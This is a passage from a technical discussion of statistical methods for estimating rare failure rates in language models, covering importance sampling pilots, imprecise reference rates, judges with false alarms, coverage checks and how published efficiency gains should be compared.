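Yang and colleagues met this problem with an event whose probability was about 10⁻¹⁰. Their estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet the event showed the largest improvement over uniform sampling in mean squared error. They therefore use the quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile of

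|log₁₀(estimate/μ)|

over repeated runs. A score of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate. Estimates ten times too high and ten times too low count equally, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

This score can test whether an estimator finds the right order of magnitude, but not whether its intervals are valid. An estimator that gives 0.7μ in nearly every run scores about 0.15, which looks excellent, even though its 99% intervals exclude the true rate nearly every time. The score also ignores the worst 5% of runs.

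Which estimation method performs better can depend on the score used to judge it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares a splitting method with an older one that tends to overestimate. Splitting did better on squared error in the logarithm of the rate, while the older method did better when the score penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that has an adjustable penalty for underestimation and stays finite when an estimate is zero. A safety team that fears missing a danger could reasonably choose a different estimator from one that fears false alarms.

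### When the reference rate is imprecise

A test of an estimator also depends on how precise the reference rate is. Parulekar and Liu use references based on 2³² runs of a small model, or about 4.3 billion. Even so many runs produce few of the rarest events:

| True rate | Expected events in 2³² runs | RSE of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |

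At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, even a perfect estimator would typically appear to be off by about half the rate. Running the estimator again does not average out this error, because every run is compared with the same reference.

The methods' errors in that study varied by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude between events, while the noise in the reference values for the rarest events was at most about 0.2 orders of magnitude. The reference values were therefore precise enough to reveal the large errors but not to distinguish methods with similar scores. When Parulekar and Liu removed events with fewer than 20 or 50 occurrences in the reference runs, the splitting method no longer beat the older one for every model, even on a score that treated both kinds of error about equally.

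A useful rule is to make the RSE of the reference no more than a third of the estimator's. The squares of the two errors add, so the reference then inflates the apparent error by at most about 5%. For an estimator with an RSE of 10%, the reference must include about 900 failures. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, that takes about 900 billion uniformly sampled inferences, unless the event has a structure that allows a calculation with less compute, as in the single-token tests of Yang and colleagues. Their references for more complex events were less precise, with an RSE of 18% for a profanity test whose probability was about 6 in 100,000.

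### When the judge raises false alarms

Even a perfect sampling method estimates only how often the judge reports a failure. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of successes that it flags. The measured rate is then

m = s · μ + f · (1 − μ).

If the true failure rate is 10 per million and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1,000 per million of the acceptable outputs, the measured rate is about 1,010 per million. Ten million inferences give about 10,100 flags, a relative standard error of 1%, and a 99% interval from 984 to 1,036 per million. This interval excludes the true rate, and a billion more inferences would only narrow it around 1,010 per million.

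Importance sampling with correct weights estimates the same wrong number. False alarms can come from ordinary outputs, so they also behave like scattered failures. In a test of 10,000 draws with λ = 0.1, about one of the 1,000 draws from P would be a false alarm. With a weight of up to 10, it would add as much as 1,000 per million to the estimate.

Automatic tests of code make such errors too. In Reichherzer and colleagues' file-loading task, the security test checks whether a program rejects a malicious file, but it also fails programs that load the file safely and do not handle the resulting error. All 13 failures in the direct counts for the two fine-tuned versions were of this kind, so neither count includes a demonstrated case of unsafe loading. For the second version, the reweighted estimate of about 3 per million is 1/24 of the direct count of 80 per million, but it may be closer to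 the rate of unsafe loading.

Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

μ = (m − f)/(s − f).

The corrected estimate inherits the uncertainty in all three inputs. If they come from independent samples, its standard error (SE) is approximately

√(SE(m)² + (1 − μ)² · SE(f)² + μ² · SE(s)²)/(s − f).

For rare failures, the main difficulty is the false-alarm rate, f. Even if the tester knows f exactly, reaching an RSE of 10% in the example takes about a billion inferences instead of ten million, because false alarms add noise to the count. If the tester also has to estimate f by having people check successes, bringing SE(f) down to one per million takes about a billion labels. With 10,000 labels, SE(f) is 316 per million, so the corrected estimate of 10 per million would have a standard error of at least 316 per million.

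The correction is practical when the false-alarm rate f is no larger than μ. If the two are equal, f is known and the judge catches every failure, the correction roughly doubles the number of inferences needed. Few validation sets are large enough to establish such a low false-alarm rate. The accuracy of Pinterest's automatic labeller was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' in relative terms, but a difference of that size is of little use in determining whether f is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. Dobi and colleagues usually leave their published measure uncorrected and monitor the labeller's error rates over time.

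### Where to spend human labels

People can review the flagged cases instead of estimating the false-alarm rate. In the example, they would check 10,100 outputs and confirm about 100 real failures, which brings the RSE back to 10%. At one minute per case, the review takes 168 hours and would cost far less than generating the ten million outputs.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, they add 100 false failures and double the estimate. A second reviewer can check the roughly 200 confirmed cases in a few hours. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, only about one false failure remains.

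Reviewing flagged outputs does not find failures that the judge missed. Checking the other outputs at random is inefficient, because finding no failures in 3,000 checks only limits the rate of missed failures to 0.1%, or 100 times μ. Running the judge on known failures is more efficient. If it flags 90 out of 100, the tester divides the confirmed rate by 0.9, and the RSE rises only from about 10.5% to 11.1%. This correction works only if the known failures resemble those that occur in use, so it can't rule out a kind of failure that neither the judge nor the tester recognises. The tester can also lower the judge's threshold so that it flags more outputs, since reviewers will remove the extra false alarms.

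Other estimators combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. Prediction-powered inference calculates the failure rate from the judge's labels on the large set, then adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one. The number of human labels it needs depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose the true failure rate is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With plenty of judge labels, the method needs about 3.3 times fewer human labels than using human labels alone. At a true rate of 10⁻⁵ and a false-alarm rate of 10⁻³, it needs 100 times as many, because false alarms outnumber failures.

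*Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* adds known limits on the judge's error rates and reports more accurate estimates than prediction-powered inference, with lower variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes such an estimator, which finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best explain both sets of labels while keeping the judge's error rates within the limits.

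The limits on f must be extremely tight when failures are rare. If the tester knows only that f is between 0.9 × 10⁻³ and 1.1 × 10⁻³, a measured rate of 1.01 × 10⁻³ is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 110 per million, even with unlimited judge labels.

A developer may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a test that estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set and adjusts the cutoff for the uncertainty in those estimates. This controls the risk of passing an unsafe model, but a safe model may almost never pass. If the judge's false-alarm rate is estimated at 10⁻³ from 10,000 labelled successes, even a model that never fails would rarely pass a test for a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. That model would be much more likely to pass if people reviewed the flagged cases, because every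 flag would be a false alarm.

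## Comparing two estimators at equal confidence bounds

A narrow interval is worth paying for only if it contains the true rate as often as it should. To compare two estimators fairly, a tester has to bring both to the same interval width and the same real coverage, then compare what each one cost:

1. Fix the input distribution, the definition of failure, the judge and the number of votes, and use the same ones for both estimators.
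2. Choose the confidence level and the target widths, relative to the failure rate, before running anything.
3. Compute both intervals with methods of equal standing, such as two normal approximations when failures are plentiful, or two limits with guaranteed coverage.
4. Repeat both measurements and check that the intervals contain a reference rate as often as they should.
5. Count every inference, including pilots that found nothing and settings that the tester tried and dropped.
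6. Divide the inferences that uniform sampling needs by those the other estimator needs, and report the result at several widths.

When both estimators use normal intervals, the gain is the same at 95% and 99% confidence because the multiplier z cancels. The gain does depend on the target width if one of the estimators needs a pilot.

### What a pilot does to the gain

Suppose the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ and a learned proposal has an efficiency gain of 10, not counting the 50,000 inferences spent on learning it. If uniform sampling needs U inferences for the target width, the gain before the pilot is g and the pilot takes B inferences, then

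real gain = U/(B + U/g).

| Target RSE | Uniform sampling | Final run | Pilot plus final run | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 111,100 | 11,110 | 61,110 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 999,900 | 99,990 | 149,990 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 99,990,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,049,000 | 9.95 |

The pilot costs the same in every row, so it matters most when the tester wants only a rough estimate.

The two estimators cost the same when B + U/g = U. Solving for U gives the break-even budget:

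U = B · g/(g − 1).

In the example, the break-even budget is about 55,600 inferences, which would give uniform sampling an RSE of 42%. A tester who is satisfied with less precision than that is better off skipping the pilot. With a gain of 2.8 the break-even budget is about 77,800, and with a gain of 1.1 it is 550,000. The break-even budget can never be smaller than the pilot, however good the proposal.

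A pilot that learns from outright failures also limits the gain in a way that does not depend on the failure rate. Suppose it needs enough draws from the original distribution to expect k failures, so that B = k/μ. Since U is about 1/(μ · RSE²),

B/U ≈ k · RSE², and the real gain is below 1/(k · RSE²).

The pilot of 50,000 draws corresponds to k = 5, so the real gain could not exceed 2.2 at an RSE of 30% or 20 at 10%, even with a perfect proposal. The limit is lower if the pilot has ten equal rounds and the first must yield five failures by itself. The whole pilot then takes 50/μ draws, which limits the gain to 2 at an RSE of 10% and 200 at 1%.

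Sharing a pilot between measurements reduces the number of pilot inferences per measurement. If the same proposal worked equally well for five versions of a model, each version's share would be 10,000 of the 50,000 inferences, and the real gain at an RSE of 30% would rise from 1.8 to 5.3. Angell and colleagues similarly choose one steered model and use it for all 313 harmful requests.

Shrinking the pilot is riskier. In a test on six coding prompts, Reichherzer and colleagues held the total number of labels fixed and varied the number of pilot responses at each candidate setting. With 32 responses per setting, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 1.84 of the direct count. With 16, two of the pilots missed an important form of failure, and the factor rose to 4.52.

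### Reusing pilot draws

A pilot's draws are also data about the failure rate, so a tester might include them in the final estimate. Kim and colleagues count only the pilot or the final sample, whichever is larger, toward the total number of draws, because the final sample can include the pilot's draws.

This treats a pilot draw as equal in value to a draw from the final proposal, which it rarely is. Their pilot samples from the original distribution in its first round and moves away from it slowly in later rounds. In the most favourable case, a model fails only when two blanks in the fruit-harvest template have particular values, and the pilot's first round reveals this. Even then, a pilot draw would provide less than half as much information, averaged over ten rounds, as a draw from the final proposal.

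Suppose the pilot draws in the earlier example have an average gain of 2, compared with 10 for the final proposal. The 50,000 pilot draws are then equivalent to 10,000 draws from the final proposal.

| Target RSE | Gain with pilot plus fresh draws | Gain with pilot reused at its real value | Gain if charged for the larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 7.1 | 10 |
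| 1% | 9.95 | 9.96 | 10 |

Kim and colleagues' published algorithm draws the whole final sample from the finished proposal, so the interval widths appear to be based on fresh draws and the inference counts on reused ones. Counting both the pilot and the final sample in full would at most double the number of inferences and so at most halve a reported gain. The largest gain, 156, would still be at least 78, but some of the 18 gains below 2 could become losses.

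Reused draws also need the right weights. In the earlier two-group example with an even split, failures inside the region (0.09% of all inputs) have a weight of 0.02 and those outside it (0.01%) have a weight of 1.98. If a tester gave these weights to draws from the original distribution, those draws would give an average estimate of

0.0009 × 0.02 + 0.0001 × 1.98 = 0.000216,

or 0.0216% instead of 0.1%. A sample made up half of such draws and half of correctly weighted ones would give an estimate 39% too low on average.

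The safe rule is to calculate each draw's importance weight from the proposal that produced it. Every round then gives an unbiased estimate, provided that its proposal can produce every failure. In the example with μ = 10⁻⁴, a simple average over 50,000 pilot draws and 90,000 final draws has an RSE of 13.2%, compared with 10.5% for the final draws alone. The simple average is worse because it gives the noisy pilot more than a third of the weight. Weighting the rounds by their precision solves this, but the tester should set those weights in advance, because a round with no failures has an estimated variance of zero and would look perfectly precise.

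Another option is to treat all the draws as one sample from a mixture of the proposals. Reichherzer and colleagues use mixture weights for their pilot draws, though only to choose a proposal. If n_j of the N draws come from proposal q_j, each draw has the weight

w = P/Σ (n_j/N) · q_j.

This estimator is unbiased when the tester fixes the list of proposals beforehand, but not exactly unbiased when later proposals depend on earlier draws, as in the cross-entropy loop. An input that happens to fail in the first round becomes more likely in later proposals, which lowers the weight of that failure. The estimate therefore tends to be slightly too low.

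Reichherzer and colleagues draw fresh responses for their final estimates, and so does *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Drawing fresh responses barely increases the number of inferences at an RSE of 1% in the example above, and the ordinary standard error formulas apply without adjustment.

### How much a coverage check can establish

An estimator whose intervals are too narrow looks more efficient than it is, so Kim and colleagues calculate gains only for settings whose 99% intervals contain the reference rate in at least 98 of 100 sets of cases.

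This is good practice, but 100 repetitions cannot separate 99% coverage from 97%. The number of misses has a binomial distribution, so a method with a true coverage of 97% passes with probability

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.03² × 0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 0.42.

| True coverage of a "99%" interval | Chance of passing with 100 repetitions | Chance of passing with 1,000 repetitions | Inflation of the gain |
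|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | over 99% | none |
| 98% | 68% | 56% | 23% |
| 97% | 42% | 3% | 41% |
| 95% | 12% | practically 0 | 73% |
| 90% | 0.2% | practically 0 | 145% |

The last column assumes that the estimates are roughly normal and centred on the true rate, and that the intervals' only fault is being too narrow. An interval with 97% coverage extends 2.17 standard errors on either side, instead of the 2.58 needed for 99%. Reaching 99% coverage at the same width takes (2.58/2.17)² = 1.41 times as many inferences, so a reported gain of 10 would really be about 7.

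Even a perfect score is limited evidence. If all 100 intervals contain the reference rate, the exact 95% lower limit on the true coverage is 96.4%. The check also cannot reject intervals that are too wide, because 100 hits out of 100 is a pass. It does detect gross errors. For example, if the reference came from uniform sampling, a method whose intervals usually miss because the proposal never reaches some of the failures would almost always fail.

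In this study, the 100 sets and the reference rate all come from the same stored answers. The check therefore tests the interval method but not whether 16 to 40 stored answers per question represent the model well. A tester measuring a real failure can do only one run, and has to rely on coverage results from events that take fewer inferences to measure and whose probability is known.

### Exact intervals against normal ones

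Kim and colleagues use exact intervals for uniform sampling and normal intervals for importance sampling. Exact intervals are wider for the same data, so this choice alone makes importance sampling look more precise when failures are few. The widths below are for 99% intervals on the expected number of failures.

| Failures | Normal width | Exact width | Apparent gain from the choice of interval |
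|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 17.7 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 1.04 |

The mismatch has little effect on their published gains. The least precise of the estimates behind those gains has an RSE of 5.05%, which uniform sampling needs about 390 failures to reach. At that count the mismatch amounts to only about 2%. It would matter much more for a model that fails once in 100,000 uses, where 300,000 uniform inferences produce about 3 failures.

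Normal intervals for both estimators would not fix the problem, because the normal interval for uniform sampling has poor coverage at such low counts. A better comparison uses a confidence limit with guaranteed coverage for each estimator, or a target width narrow enough that both estimates are based on at least 100 failures of fairly even weight.

### Choosing settings after seeing the results

Reporting only the best-performing setting favors a method with adjustable settings over uniform sampling, which has none. Kim and colleagues take the narrowest interval for each number of inferences over all the pilot sizes and final sample sizes they tried, but a tester has to choose a pilot size before knowing the results.

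The paper tests three values of λ, the share of draws from the original distribution. Picking the best of the three for each combination of model, template and votes raises the median gain from 2.8, at λ = 0.1, to 3.3. Even for Gemini's diffuse failures on the popcorn template, the best value always gives a gain between 1.1 and 1.2.

The gains in that study also correspond to different levels of precision. With 16 votes on the sugar template, Qwen's gain is 6.9 at an RSE of 5.05% for λ = 0.1, and 5.6 at an RSE of 2.78% for λ = 0.5. These gains therefore don't show which value of λ is better at the same precision.

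Noise makes the problem worse when researchers estimate a gain from a few repeated runs. Liu and colleagues, for example, estimated a gain of 2.16 for their best version of splitting from 40 runs. In the same test, 40 runs of uniform sampling would contain about 7 failures in total, and they would show a gain of at least 2.16 over uniform sampling's own theoretical variance about 7% of the time by chance alone. There would be about an even chance that at least one of ten independent settings reached 2.16, even if none were better than uniform sampling. The best version clearly differs from uniform sampling, because it rarely finished a run without finding a failure, but the size of its gain is much less certain. A new set of runs with that version alone would give a fairer figure.

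Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on some templates or prompts and reporting the gain on others. They should also tune each estimator separately, because the choice of a shared setting can determine the result. Reichherzer and colleagues compared extrapolation and importance sampling at two sampling points, one chosen for each method. Importance sampling's median error was a factor of 1.35 at the point chosen for extrapolation and 1.19 at its own. Extrapolation's median error was a factor of 1.36 at its own point, but 134 at the one chosen for importance sampling.

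Excluding cases where a method gives no estimate is another form of selection. Reichherzer and colleagues' method gave no estimate in 7 of 23 cases under the strictest version of its rule for choosing a sampling point. In that test, they counted a missing estimate for one of their 35 main failure rates as an infinite error. For someone who needs an estimate every time, comparing only completed estimates would overstate the accuracy of a method that sometimes gives none.

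### What recent studies mean by a gain

Several recent studies report that their method needs some number of times fewer samples than uniform sampling, but they calculate that number differently.

| Study | What the comparison measures | Preparation included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Inferences needed for equal 99% interval width | Yes, as the larger of the pilot and the final sample | Up to 156 |
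| Liu and colleagues | Variance of uniform sampling divided by variance of the method, for the same number of samples | No training needed; work to group responses not counted | Up to 2.16 on the main prompt |
| Yang and colleagues, before training costs | Responses needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a chosen factor of the true rate | No | About 84,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, with training costs | Computing time needed for the same standard | Yes | About 950 |
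| Angell and colleagues | Samples needed to match an estimate from 10,000 uniform samples | Apparently not | 10 to 20 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Error against direct counts, with labels and samples listed separately | Yes | No single gain |

The ratio of two estimators' variances equals the gain at equal interval width when both estimates are roughly normal. Liu and colleagues derive their formula for very large samples, where this condition holds. In their own runs, even the best version had an RSE of about 160%, which is too imprecise for a normal interval.

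Both of Yang and colleagues' results are averages over the same ten events, which have probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in responses of 50 tokens, and both require 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten. Including the computation used for training reduces the gain from 84,000 to 950. Training generates 38,400 responses and also updates the proposal, which together take as much computation as roughly 95,000 ordinary responses. Counting only the generated responses would therefore understate the computation used for training by a factor of about 2.5.

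A factor of ten is a loose standard, so the fixed overhead of training greatly reduces the gain. In the three-token test with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵, for example, including training reduced the gain from 388 to 1.4. An RSE of 10% would take about 3.3 million uniform responses. If the gain excluding training stayed at 388, the gain including it would be about 43. In practice it would probably be lower, because the proposal's advantage tends to shrink as the required accuracy rises.

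Agreement with a reference is the hardest measure to convert into an interval width, because the reference also has error. At a failure rate of 10⁻³, a reference estimated from 10,000 uniform samples has a relative standard error (RSE) of 32%. Suppose one method has an RSE of 30% and another has 10%, so the first would need nine times as many samples to match the second. Their mean squared relative distances from the reference would be 0.19 and 0.11, a ratio of only 1.7. Agreement can therefore hide a real gain, and it can just as easily suggest a gain that doesn't exist.

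Comparing estimators by how far their average estimate is from the reference can also produce a ranking from noise. On their story prompt, the average estimate from Liu and colleagues' best version of splitting was 4% away from the reference, compared with 10% for Twisted SMC and 35% for a steered proposal. The standard errors of these averages over 40 runs are about 25%, 55% and 47% of the reference rate, so all three are compatible with no bias. The spread of the runs is better evidence for splitting than the distance of their average from the reference.

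### Labels against samples

The ranking of two methods can also depend on whether a tester pays mainly for generating outputs or for labelling them. Reichherzer and colleagues compared their extrapolation method, which labels only its final batch, with importance sampling that used a labelled pilot.

| Task and method | Labels | Samples | Median error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions, extrapolation | 14,300 | 50,200 | 1.36 |
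| Short expressions, importance sampling | 56,100 | 56,100 | 1.19 |
| Function bodies, extrapolation | 7,200 | 19,000 | 1.39 |
| Function bodies, importance sampling | 20,700 | 20,700 | 1.42 |

On short expressions, importance sampling used 3.9 times as many labels as extrapolation but only 1.12 times as many samples. A program labels these outputs with almost no compute, so a tester could get importance sampling's smaller typical error by drawing about 12% more samples. If people had to label the outputs at one minute each, labeling would take about 240 hours for extrapolation and 935 for importance sampling. Many testers would then choose extrapolation despite its larger error.

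On function bodies, the median errors are almost equal, so extrapolation has the advantage in both units, though only by about 9% in samples. The medians don't reflect the large errors that importance sampling made on some of these tasks.

To turn the two counts into one cost, a tester can multiply each by its price:

total cost = samples × price per sample + labels × price per label.

The comparison should include any extra computing each sample requires. Both methods here run two versions of the model for every altered response, while uniform sampling runs one. The savings in money or computing time can therefore be much smaller than the savings in samples.

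### A checklist for a claimed gain

- **Meaning:** Does the gain compare interval widths at equal confidence? If it measures agreement with a reference, look for the number of failures behind that reference.
- **Precision:** At what RSE did the researchers measure it? Recalculate it for the precision you need with U/(B + U/g).
- **Pilot:** Does the total include the pilot, training and abandoned attempts? If the study charges only for the larger of the pilot and the final sample, the gain with fresh draws could be as low as half the reported one.
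- **Weights:** If the estimate reuses pilot draws, does each weight refer to the proposal that produced the draw?
- **Coverage:** How many repetitions support the stated coverage? With only 100, a "99%" interval may really cover 97%, which would inflate the gain by about 41%.
- **Intervals:** Do both estimators use comparable intervals, with at least 100 failures behind each?
- **Settings:** Did the researchers choose the settings before the final comparison? If not, look for the result of one fixed setting over all the tasks.
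- **Missing cases:** What happened when a method found no failures or gave no estimate?
- **Unit:** Does the gain count inferences, generations, labels or computing time, and which of these will you pay for?
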